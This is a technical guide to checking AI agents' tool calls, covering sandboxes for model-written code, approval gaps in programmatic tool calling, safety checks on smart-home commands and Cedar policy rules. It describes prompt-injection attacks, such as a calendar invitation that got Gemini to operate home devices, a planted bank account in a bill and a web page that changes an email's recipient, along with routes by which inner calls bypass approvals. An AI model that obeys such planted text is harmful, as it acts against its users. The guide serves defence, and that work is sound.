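|---|---|---|
| Language | Code for an interpreter the tool should not start | Any general-purpose language can delete files |
| Length | Programs too long for anyone to review | One line can delete a folder |
| Syntax tree | Malformed code, and calls to functions that the rules forbid | The values those calls will receive |
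| Imports | Libraries for network access or starting other programs | What the permitted libraries can do |
| Surrounding parameters | Requests for too much time or memory, extra packages, other folders or network access | Anything the program does within those limits |

A syntax tree represents a program as nested operations, such as a function call with its arguments beneath it. A gate that searches the program's text for `open` also matches the word in a comment, while the tree shows whether the program calls the function. If the file name is in a variable, though, the tree doesn't show which file the program will open.

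A list of permitted imports prevents accidents better than attacks. Code that is allowed to import pandas can use it to write files and fetch web pages, and Python can load libraries without an ordinary import statement. Installing a package can run code that its author wrote, so a `packages` parameter is a second way to run code. The developer can install approved versions in advance and remove the parameter.

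These checks are still useful because they can reject a program before it runs. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that a sandbox acts only at run time, so a half-executed script can leave an inconsistent state. For example, a script that reorganises 200 files might stop after moving 120 of them.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes a procedure that uses both methods. It parses the code, applies detection rules (typically 50 to 100), asks a person about high-risk programs, runs the code in a container, and checks the output. The procedure adds a delay of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container has to start from scratch.

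### The sandbox and its settings

A sandbox applies its rules when a program tries to open a file or connect to a server. By then the file name or address has its final value, so the sandbox doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

Sandboxes differ in how they separate a program from the machine it runs on. A container gives the program its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A micro-virtual machine imitates a small separate computer. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) also covers gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, and WebAssembly engines, which run code in a restricted memory area.

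Wang and Zheng argue in *Sandlock* (2026) that containers and micro-virtual machines need extra privileges, take longer to start and come with images to maintain, while simple wrappers around a process give weak guarantees. They propose a lightweight Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights. Start-up time may matter less now, since Microsoft reports in *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) that its micro-virtual machine, Hyperlight, starts in milliseconds.

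Many deployment rules can be written as sandbox settings. In Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight* (2026), the package that connects Hyperlight to agents, an administrator lists the folders and internet domains the code may reach. A domain can be limited to GET requests, which normally only fetch data. By default, the code may run for 30 seconds and return up to 20 files, with at most 5 MiB per file and 20 MiB in total.

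The model can't extend the 30 seconds, because the time limit isn't a parameter of the tool. If a tool does let the model choose, the gate should cap the value:

time allowed = min(time requested, deployment limit)

### Code that calls tools

Many agents let a program call the agent's other tools, so the model does not have to read every result before the next call. In Microsoft's sample task, which involves dozens of calls, this reduced the time from 27.81 to 13.23 seconds and the tokens from 6,890 to 2,489.

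Suppose a program looks up customers with overdue bills and calls `send_email` for each one. The list of recipients doesn't exist until the program runs, so the gate can't check it beforehand. Each call the program makes therefore has to pass the same gate as a direct call, with the same schema, deployment rules and approvals, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

Only some current products make this possible. The details come from OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, OpenClaw's *Code Mode*, Microsoft's two documents, and the documentation of LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

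| Product | What happens to an inner call | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Returns to the developer's application, if the application runs that tool | The application can require it for each call |
| Anthropic | Pauses the program and returns to the application | The application can require it for each call |
| Cloudflare | Passes through a runtime that intercepts every connector call | For each call that needs it, with the arguments shown |
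| OpenClaw | Takes the same path as a direct call | The same as for a direct call |
| Microsoft | Bypasses the agent's usual checks on function calls | One decision for the whole program |
| LangChain | Bypasses the normal tool path | Not enforced for inner calls |

Even in the first two products, the application has to check the calls. OpenAI tells developers to check arguments and permissions on every inner call, and recommends direct calls by default for writes. Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for inner calls, so their form may go unchecked until they reach the gate. Anthropic's setting for which tools a program may call guides the model but doesn't enforce the restriction. A gate that needs to enforce it can read the `caller` field, which shows whether a call came from a program.

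An application's gate also can't check a call that runs entirely on the provider's servers. According to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the library's approvals don't apply to tools that run there. OpenAI can pause a program for approval of a call to an MCP server, while Anthropic doesn't let programs call tools from its MCP connector.

Waiting for a person to approve a call can also lead to duplicate calls. In Anthropic's system, the program stops waiting after about four minutes, and the model typically tries the call again. If someone then approves both requests, the agent may send the same email twice, so the gate should cancel a request once it has timed out. Cloudflare ends the run while it waits, then reruns the code from the beginning after approval, returning recorded results for calls it has already made. This lets approval take hours, but the rerun fails unless the program repeats the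 same calls in the same order. Refusing a call doesn't undo earlier ones. If a user rejects the third email, the first two have already been sent.

Microsoft's single approval is reasonable for a program that only looks things up, and the company advises keeping tools with side effects as direct tools. If a developer offers the same tool by both routes, its approval rule depends on which one the model chooses. For tools that need its policy checks, Microsoft also recommends enforcing authorization inside the tool's own function. In any framework, a developer can do this by wrapping the function:

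```python
def guarded(name, function, gate):
    def call(**arguments):
        checked = gate.check(name, arguments)
        return function(**checked)
    return call

send_email = guarded("send_email", send_email_unchecked, gate)
```

Here `gate.check` raises an error if it rejects the call, and otherwise returns the arguments in canonical form. The developer registers only the guarded version, so calls by either route go through the gate.

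The gate may still have no record of where an argument came from. An address that a program extracted from a stranger's email looks the same as one the user typed. Microsoft warns that FIDES, its system for labelling data and enforcing policies on it, doesn't track values inside generated code. As a precaution, the gate can treat every argument from a program as untrusted once that program has read untrusted content.

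A product can apply approvals to inner calls and still isolate the code poorly. OpenClaw applies approvals to inner calls, but its default way of running code is not a security boundary. It also offers a stricter option. LangChain isolates the code by default but doesn't enforce approvals on inner calls. Its optional file access also ignores permissions, so LangChain advises leaving it off for agents that rely on permissions.

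### Checking what a tool's own code does

A gate normally assumes that a tool does what its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Brown University that checks this by combining code analysis with sandboxes. The paper applies it to tools written by other developers, not to programs written by the model. One example is a file-writing tool that also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description omits. That may be acceptable for an open-source project but not for a company's private code.

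The design works as follows:

1. An analyser reads the tool's code and lists the types of effect it can have, such as writing files or using the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts settings for one particular call.
3. The analyser verifies that the code uses these sandboxes and passes them the settings unchanged.
4. When the model requests the tool, a policy engine on the user's side compares its types of effect with what the policy permits for that task. The engine either refuses the call or sends it with suitable settings, such as the one folder where it may write.

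Code analysis alone can show that a tool writes files, but not where, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. Relying on it safely would mean blocking the tool even when the path was fine. The small sandbox has access to the actual path, so it can permit that write.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions:

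| Protection | Harmless versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Hybrid design | 3 | 3 |

In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key in the harmful version and only a debugging setting in the harmless one. The hybrid design can hide the file from the publishing command or cut off the command's network access. The fixed sandbox treats both versions the same, so it lets the agent publish the key.

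Six cases that the designers chose themselves show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail. The prototype also received a ready-made policy for each case, so it did not have to work out what the user permits, which is difficult. It analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false blocks with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. In a full version, tool developers would also have to change their code, and remote servers would have to prove which program they are running.

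For code that a model writes, a developer can use analysis to find the types of effect and a sandbox to check the actual values.

### A data-analysis tool

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about its sales. The code may read one folder but not change it, and it has no network access, 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory. The tool has one parameter, `code`, with a limit of 20,000 characters. With Docker, a widely used container program, the sandbox could look like this:

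```sh
docker run --rm --interactive \
  --network none \
  --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g \
  --pids-limit 256 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/sales,dst=/data,readonly \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL \
  sales-analysis:3 \
  timeout --signal=KILL 30 python -
```

The model controls none of this text, because the agent program sends the code to Python as input and not as part of the command. The code can save files only in a 64 MB temporary folder, which disappears after the run. The agent program should also limit how much output it reads, since a program can print a lot in 30 seconds.

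| What the program does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Totals revenue by region | It prints the totals |
| Saves a cleaned table over the original | The system refuses the write |
| Downloads exchange rates | The connection fails |
| Loads a table that needs 3 GB | The system stops it at the memory limit |
| Loops forever | `timeout` stops it after 30 seconds |
| Counts refunds as sales | It prints a wrong total |

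*A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) warns that generated code could accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data. These settings protect the sales files and limit the memory, but several harms remain possible:

- The answer may be wrong, as with the refunds. If the agent keeps the code with the answer, an analyst can check it and run it again.
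- Private data can leave through the output. Whatever the program prints goes to the model, and the agent's other tools may send it further. The folder should therefore contain only the data the analysis needs.
- The data may contain a prompt injection, for example in a customer's comment, which the model reads if the program prints it.
- Many permitted runs can add up to a large bill. A thousand runs of 30 seconds take more than eight hours of computing time, so the gate should also limit the number of runs.
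- The code may escape through a flaw in Docker or in the kernel it shares with the host. Prompt updates reduce this risk, and so does a micro-virtual machine.
- A later change may open a way out. If the developer lets the program call an email tool, it can send data despite `--network none`, because that tool runs outside the sandbox.

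## Checking commands to devices in the home

The effects of a command to a heater or a door lock can't be discarded after a run, as a developer's sandbox can. The right value for such a command also depends on the state of the house. Heating a room to 21 °C makes sense on a winter evening when the family is in, but not when they are on holiday. One tool also often controls many kinds of device. A `turn_on` tool may control both a bedside lamp and an oven, and an `open` tool both a curtain and a garage door.

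### How Home Assistant gives a model access

Home Assistant is an open-source program that controls the devices in a home. According to its developer documentation, the built-in interface for language models, the Assist API, can reach only the entities (devices or their functions) that the household has exposed to it. The interface doesn't permit administrative tasks.

Home Assistant assembles the model's tools each time a user makes a request. The code that supplies them can vary the tools by the device the request came from, so a developer could include an unlocking tool for requests from a phone but not for those from a speaker beside an open window. Each tool has a schema for its parameters. When the model calls a tool, Home Assistant converts the arguments, validates them against the schema, and then runs the tool's code.

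The documentation doesn't describe any confirmation step or check on the state of the house before that code runs, so developers have to write these themselves. Tools carry the same four risk hints as in the Model Context Protocol, but the hints are meant to help the model decide when to call a tool, and they don't block calls. The rules for a lock belong in the tool's own code, because Home Assistant can also serve its tools to other agents over that protocol.

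The list of exposed entities protects a device only if the household restricts the model to that list. The settings offer two sets of tools: "Device control", which reaches only exposed entities, and "Home Assistant", which reaches everything. Home Assistant limits the second set to administrators and doesn't allow it on voice satellites, the small speakers that people place around a house. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also bypassed the list, because it found the Assist API too limited and wrote its own tools for a more general interface. It then left critical devices out of its test home to reduce the risk.

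A household can let the model do one sensitive job by writing a script for that job and exposing the script to the model. The model can then call the script directly as a tool, as Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains. For example, a script could open the garage only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., while the garage door itself is not exposed to the model.

### Confirmations in Google's assistant

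Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies whose devices work with Google Assistant, describes confirming a command with either a yes-or-no question or a PIN. The Assistant sends the command to the device maker's service, which can respond that it needs confirmation. The Assistant then asks the user and sends the command again with the user's answer. The service checks the PIN before it acts, so the final decision doesn't depend on how a model understood the conversation.

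To get a product certified, its maker must require a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window. Locking a door or arming an alarm requires at most a yes-or-no confirmation. The same on-off command can therefore require a PIN for a camera but no confirmation for a lamp. The maker can also make confirmation depend on the situation, as in Google's example of a door that requires it only if the user's key fob isn't nearby.

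A yes-or-no question can include the value the device is about to use. When a user says "Set AC mode to heat", Google Assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees, a number the user never mentioned. This is a good way to expose a wrong argument, but it doesn't establish who is speaking, and Google advises against it for security devices. A developer who adopts the PIN check for an LLM agent should collect the PIN outside the conversation. Otherwise the model could reuse it in a later call that the user didn't request.

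Confirmations became more important after Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that text planted in a calendar invitation could get Google's Gemini assistants to operate devices in a home. They rated switching on a boiler as a moderate safety impact and opening a window as a severe one, because a burglar could climb in.

Google's reply, printed in the paper, lists more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* adds reminders that steer the model back to the user's task, notices to users, and training on examples of attacks. Most of these measures make the model less likely to follow such instructions. For a device command, only the confirmation still works after the model has followed a planted instruction.

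Google tested the measures internally, but its reply gives no success rates. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and judged that the measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. This assessment is plausible, but it is based on their scoring method rather than a measured rate of blocked attacks.

### How often models get device commands right

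Models also send wrong commands even when there is no attacker. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions. An instruction is valid if the home has the device and the device has the requested function. If it is invalid, the model should return an error. A run succeeds only if every operation in the instruction is correct.

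| Instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, invalid | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Several devices, all valid | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 0.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, some valid | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

The 0% success rate overstates how badly GPT-4o did. It scored 55% on the same instructions under a measure that gives partial credit, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its success rate to 62%. Some of its errors were only in formatting, such as quotation marks around the name of a mode.

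Other errors would have made the wrong change. When a user asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, the model set it to 20. A tool that takes the amount of the change and does the subtraction itself would prevent this. In another case, a user asked for a stronger setting on the air purifier in a storage room that didn't have one, and the model sent the command anyway. A gate can catch that call by checking that the device exists, but this check won't help if the model picks a different device that does exist.

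An instruction can be valid in HomeBench and still be unsafe. For example, an instruction to unlock the front door at three in the morning is valid if the home has a front door with a lock, and HomeBench counts it as a success when the model obeys.

Newer models do better. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoEvo-RSI* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 75.1% of HomeBench's valid instructions for several devices and 83.5% of the invalid ones. Their prompts may differ from those used in 2025, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

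A harder test suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDCB*, tested 22 models on simulated devices whose effects develop over time. Changing a thermostat's setting, for instance, doesn't warm the room at once. These are some of the results, where the last column also includes tasks with cars and phones:

| Model | Tasks in the home | Impossible requests handled correctly |
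|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.2% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.4% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better than Astra in the home but much worse on impossible requests, so a developer who chose a model by its overall score could miss a difference that matters for safety. The last row is relevant because some households run a small model on their own computer, and one of Home Assistant's integrations uses a slightly older Qwen model of about that size by default.

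These failure rates don't measure harm. In one type of task, 129 of Astra's 132 failed attempts gave the right list of devices but added an answer nobody had asked for. Zhu and colleagues also found that Astra's success rate fell by 36.3 percentage points when instructions left out details, as people's requests to their homes often do. An example is "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer" instead of a request for 20% brightness.

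### A thermostat with two units

Consider a tool `set_temperature(device, value, unit)`. A user who thinks in Fahrenheit asks for 72 degrees in the living room, which is a comfortable 22.2 °C:

(72 − 32) × 5/9 = 22.2

The model sends this instead:

```json
{
  "device": "living_room",
  "value": 72,
  "unit": "celsius"
}
```

No living room reaches 72 °C, so the heating would simply run without a break until something else stopped it. Four checks could apply:

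- The type check requires `value` to be a number and `unit` to be "celsius" or "fahrenheit".
- The device's bound allows 5 to 30 °C for a room thermostat.
- The hourly limit refuses a setting more than 3 °C away from any setting of the past hour.
- The empty-house rule allows 7 to 17 °C when nobody is at home.

Suppose every thermostat has been at 20 °C for the past hour, and someone is at home except where the table says otherwise:

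| Call | Type check | Device's bound | Hourly limit | Empty-house rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" as the value | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| 72 °C instead of 72 °F | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Doesn't apply |
| 28 °C instead of 18 °C | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Doesn't apply |
| 22 °C just after everyone has left | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| 22 °C in the nursery instead of the living room | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Doesn't apply |

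None of the checks catches the last error, which only a comparison with the user's words could reveal.

The gate has to convert the temperature to one unit before checking it. If it compared the bare numbers with a range of 5 to 30 °C, it would reject a correct request for 72 °F and accept 20 °F, which is about −7 °C. Each device also needs its own range. A hot-water tank may properly run at 60 °C, but a range wide enough to allow that would be far too wide for a bedroom.

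For room heating, a bound on the temperature catches every ordinary confusion of units, because comfortable Fahrenheit values are impossible room temperatures in Celsius. A bound can miss the same mistake with an oven. If a recipe calls for slow roasting at 225 °F (about 107 °C), the oven will also accept 225 °C, so the agent should read an oven temperature back with its unit before it heats anything.

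The hourly limit covers every setting from the past hour, not only the latest, so a model can't raise the temperature from 20 to 29 °C in three small steps. It also blocks some legitimate changes, such as when a family comes home to a house at 14 °C and wants 20 °C at once. The developer could exempt changes that end between, say, 18 and 22 °C when someone is at home.

A rule for an empty house depends on sensors, which can be wrong. A system that counts phones, for example, misses a small child or a grandmother without one. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), which tests the safety of smart homes, distinguishes home, away and sleep modes, and one of its rules keeps the temperature within a set range whenever people are at home or asleep. When the mode is in doubt, the gate should apply whichever mode is stricter for that command. It should treat the house as occupied if the request is to turn the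 heating off in January, and as empty if the request is to unlock the door.

The readings must also be fresh. *SimuHome* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 needed over 100 seconds for the most demanding tasks in a simulated home, and the last person could leave in that time. The gate should therefore read the sensors when the call arrives instead of relying on the state in the model's prompt. Even a fresh reading can mislead. *HomeLoop* (2026) points out that an agent without a camera or robot learns what a device reports but can't look for the cause. If the bedroom is cold because a window is open, more heat is the wrong response, and a rule that checks the window sensor would help more than a tighter bound.

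### A door with no safe value

The tool `unlock_door(door)` has one parameter, and its schema can list the doors of the house. Every value on the list is right when the owner is standing in the hall with a guest outside, and dangerous when the house is empty, so the gate has to check the circumstances:

```python
def check_unlock(door, request, house):
    if door != request.door_named_by_user:
        return "refuse"
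    if request.model_read_untrusted_text:
        return "refuse"
    if house.occupancy != "home" or house.alarm_armed:
        return "refuse"
    if not request.pin_verified:
        return "hold"
    return "allow"
```

The agent program fills in `request` and `house`, and the model can't change them. The second condition is a simple use of provenance, in which the gate refuses to unlock anything if the model has read an email or a web page since the user spoke. The occupancy test also blocks the call when the value is "unknown". If the gate holds a call to wait for the PIN, it should repeat the other tests afterwards, since the state of the house may have changed.

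An agent that listens through a microphone may overhear words that nobody meant for it, a problem that doesn't arise with files and shells. In seven of the 19 scenarios in *PromptShield Home* (2026), a pilot test with recordings from a real residence, the agent hears speech addressed to someone or something else, and the correct decision is to block. Someone who mutters that she must remember to unlock the back door hasn't asked the agent to unlock it. Nineteen scenarios are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they are useful models for test cases, especially the pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether a room is empty.

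These rules will annoy people, such as an owner who has locked herself out and can't get in because the gate blocks the unlock command when nobody is at home. I would accept that inconvenience, because she can use a keypad or the lock's own app, which can check who she is without involving the model. For the same reason, Google's guide lets a service send users to the device's app after too many wrong PINs.

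After sending a command, the program should report the state the lock returns. Google's sample reply has separate fields for whether a door is locked and whether the lock has jammed. If the agent reports "locked" because the call succeeded, a jammed lock could leave the door unlocked without the user knowing.

### Groups of devices and unclear names

A command to "turn everything off" can shut down the freezer, the router and the burglar alarm. The gate should expand a group into a list of devices, much as it resolves a path to its canonical form, and then apply each device's own rules. It must repeat this for every call, since a household may add a device to a group months after writing the rules.

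Errors are also more likely when an instruction involves several devices. In HomeBench, o3-mini succeeded on 83.8% of valid instructions for one device, but on 57.5% of those for several devices, which involve three on average. This is close to the 59% (0.838³) expected for three devices if errors were independent.

Agents sometimes send commands to devices that the user's request didn't involve. In *AdaHome* (2026), a comparison of assistants on small local models, one system had a false-positive rate of 37.8% because it overinterpreted plain commands and activated devices without reason. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) measures this error as the excessive control rate, the share of tasks with commands beyond those required. A developer can track this rate and hold any call that controls a device in a room the user didn't mention.

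When the rules block only some of the commands in a group, the agent can usually carry out the rest, but it must tell the user which ones it didn't carry out. If "good night" turns off the lights but fails to arm the alarm, the user may see the dark house and assume that everything worked.

Unclear names need a similar rule. If a house has two bedrooms, "the bedroom heater" matches two devices, and the gate should return both names so that the model can ask which one the user means. The user's location often makes this clear, and Home Assistant passes each tool the identity of the device where the conversation began. Relying on location is good enough for a lamp, because the user can see a wrong guess and correct it, but the agent should ask if the unclear name refers to a lock or an oven.

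### Limits that stay in the device

A boiler has a cut-out that stops it from overheating, and a powered garage door reverses when it meets an obstacle. These protections must keep working whatever the agent or the gate does, because people also control devices from wall switches, phone apps and other hubs, whose commands don't pass through the agent's gate. The gate may also have a bug, or the network may fail just after the agent has turned something on.

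Two protections help much more than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each fails on one in a thousand dangerous commands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If both read the same faulty temperature sensor, they may fail together once in a thousand. The device should therefore use its own sensor and its own fixed limit, and the agent should have no tool that can change that limit. A lock should also open by hand from the inside, so that people can escape a fire even if the agent isn't working.

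The device's limits can't replace the gate either. A boiler's cut-out protects the boiler and the building, but it won't stop a nursery from reaching 30 °C. Zhu and colleagues say that good results in their simulation don't show that an agent is ready to control real devices. For locks, heating and other safety-critical equipment, they call for independent safety validation, human oversight, a way to reverse actions, and specific limits on high-risk commands.

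## Writing rules for one deployment

The schema for `delete_backups` accepts any well-formed bucket name, including the name of a bucket full of customer data. One company may want its agent to clean up such a bucket every month, while another may want its agent never to touch it. Each can write its choice as a deployment rule, a condition on calls that applies to one installation.

A limit belongs in a rule if it depends on something the tool's developer can't know in advance:

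| What the limit depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | Only an administrator may delete backups |
| The environment | The agent may delete test data but not customer data |
| The current state | A refund requires an order that nobody has refunded yet |
| Earlier calls | The agent may not email outsiders after reading salary records |
| Totals so far | Purchases may not exceed $250 a day |

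### The parts of a rule

A rule has four parts: the tool it covers, a condition on the arguments, the facts that the gate looks up, and a decision.

| Tool | Condition on the arguments | Facts consulted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_backups` | `bucket` is the production bucket, and `dry_run` is false | None | Refuse |
| `issue_refund` | `amount` is more than the customer paid | The order record | Refuse |
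| `send_payment` | `recipient` is new to this user | The user's request and the payment history | Hold for approval |

Some calls match no rule, often because somebody has just connected a new tool. The gate should refuse these calls by default. This is a nuisance, because the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a permission for it. But allowing them by default would let the agent use the tool with any arguments until someone noticed.

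Other calls match both a permission and a prohibition. A gate could follow the more specific rule or the later one, but then nobody could tell what a prohibition does without reading all the other rules. If prohibitions always override permissions, whoever writes a prohibition can rely on it whatever permissions colleagues add later. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, resolves conflicts this way, and its documentation gives the same reason. The drawback is that any exception must be written into the prohibition.

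### Protecting the production bucket

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each call against Cedar rules before the tool receives it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write the rules in Cedar or have the service translate them from ordinary language.

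Suppose a shop keeps backups of its test system in `shop-staging` and backups of customer data in `shop-production`. The staff want the agent to delete old test backups. In production it may only preview a deletion, by setting `dry_run` to true. Two rules achieve this, using the syntax in AWS's *Common policy patterns*:

```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BackupTool___delete_backups",
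  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/backups"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "backup-operator" &&
  ["shop-staging", "shop-production"].contains(context.input.bucket)
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BackupTool___delete_backups",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/backups"
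)
when { context.input.bucket == "shop-production" }
unless {
  context.input has dry_run &&
  context.input.dry_run == true
};
```

In each rule, `principal` is the caller, `action` is the tool and `resource` is the gateway. The caller's role comes from a login token, and `context.input` holds the arguments the model supplied. The `unless` clause creates an exception to the prohibition, but as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, an exempted call still needs a matching permission.

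If the caller has the role except where the table says otherwise, the gateway decides as follows:

| Call | Permission | Prohibition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop-staging`, 90 days, real run | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| `shop-production`, 90 days, preview | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| `shop-production`, 30 days, real run | Matches | Matches | Refuse |
| `billing-archive`, 90 days, real run | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refuse |
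| `shop-staging`, 90 days, real run, caller without the role | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refuse |

The gateway blocks the real run on the production bucket, and would still block it if a colleague later added a permission for every bucket. It blocks `billing-archive` only because no rule permits that bucket. Every other tool at the gateway is also blocked by default, so if a team wrote only the prohibition, the gateway would block all calls.

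AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the tools' definitions and requires rules to validate against it. A rule with a misspelled argument name should fail validation before anyone relies on it. But validation can't detect a wrong limit. AWS gives the limit in its sample refund rule as "$500 or less", but the rule's condition is `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, conditions on a call can use only its arguments and the caller's identity. They can't depend on how many backups remain or on earlier calls, so the tool itself still has to protect the last few backups. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, which run a developer's own code before or after each call. That code could look up the backup count or earlier calls. Cedar also returns only "allow" or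 "deny", so holding a call for approval requires other software.

### When a fact is missing

The prohibition checks that `dry_run` exists before reading it, because Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation causes an error. Without that check, Cedar would skip the prohibition for a production call that left out `dry_run`, and the permission would let the call through. If the tool treated the missing value as false, it would delete customer backups. The tool's schema requires `dry_run`, but the rule is safer if it doesn't depend on schema validation having run.

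One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example in which one rule permits all network connections and another forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The program supplies that value only for connections from the administrators' network. For any other connection to the endpoint, the missing value causes an error in the second rule, and Cedar allows the connection.

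Cedar's designers decided against refusing every request that caused an error, because a single faulty rule, added to a hundred that worked, could suddenly block a whole application. That is a reasonable choice for a general-purpose language, but it means that a rule stops applying when a fact it needs is missing. This makes a refusal more likely if the rule is a permission, but may let a dangerous call through if it is a prohibition.

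Authors can guard against this by testing for the fact with `has`, as above, or by making sure the program always supplies a value. A developer who runs the Cedar engine directly can also refuse any call whose evaluation reported an error.

The same choice arises with other gates when a database is slow or a record doesn't exist. For high-impact parameters, the gate should refuse the call or hold it until the missing fact is available. If the payment records went down, all payments would then stop, which is usually better than paying without the check.

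### Facts and claims

A gate should take its facts from records and tool results, never from the model's own output. Suppose a refund tool has a parameter called `manager_approved`. The model might set it to true because it misread a conversation, or because a customer told it to in an email. The gate should check for the approval in the system where managers record their decisions. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the runtime can't supply such facts reliably, the decision may depend on information produced by the model the rule is supposed to control.

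A rule can still use an argument that determines what the tool does. The rule checks the same `bucket` name that the tool acts on, even if the model chose the wrong bucket. An `environment` argument that only described the bucket would be useless as evidence, because the model could write "staging" beside the name of the production bucket.

Tool results are reliable evidence for only some facts. A bank's system can establish an account balance, but an email claiming that the customer agreed to a payment shows only that someone wrote it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules under which content from tool results can't establish the user's consent. Acceptable sources for a value include the user's request and records that the operator maintains.

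### Rules about where a value came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December electricity bill, and an attacker has added a line to the bill with a different account number. The model calls `send_payment` with that account and an amount of $80. The account number is well formed, the amount is ordinary, and the user is allowed to make payments. No format or range check would stop the call. The gate has to check where the account number came from, which here is a document that someone else wrote.

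A provenance rule could allow payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the payment history, and hold all other payments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' actions, similarly distinguishes tools by where their arguments may come from. A search tool might accept text from any web page, while a tool that sends email or changes a database might accept only arguments from the user's intent, verified tool results or explicit approval.

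The gate should apply such a rule to each argument separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The body of the email has to come from the page, so the agent can't do the task if the gate refuses every call that the page has influenced. If the gate accepts them all, a hidden instruction on the page can change the recipient. Checking each argument separately lets the page supply the body but not the recipient.

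Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and each role a minimum level of trust. When a program combines two values, the result has the lower trust of the two:

trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

A recipient assembled from the user's words and a web page therefore counts as coming from the page.

*NOMOS* (2026) examines a provenance rule that admits only targets the user named, and finds that how much legitimate work the rule blocks depends on how often tasks use targets that the agent discovers by reading. "Pay Anna $40" names the recipient, but "Pay the invoices in my inbox" doesn't, so the rule would block every payment in the second task. It can't distinguish a supplier's account from one that an attacker planted.

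Accepting recipients from the payment history would reduce these false blocks, but the history may contain a hundred suppliers, and the model may pay the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to her manager, and the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a provenance check accepts the address.

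They built 50 test cases of this kind. A gate that checked only provenance let all 50 through. Their gate, which also compared each value with a statement of what the user had asked for, stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A stricter check, which required the value to appear word for word in the request, stopped the same 50 but refused 16 of the legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or a server by another name. Their gate avoided this by using hand-compiled lists that map phrases such as "my manager" to addresses.

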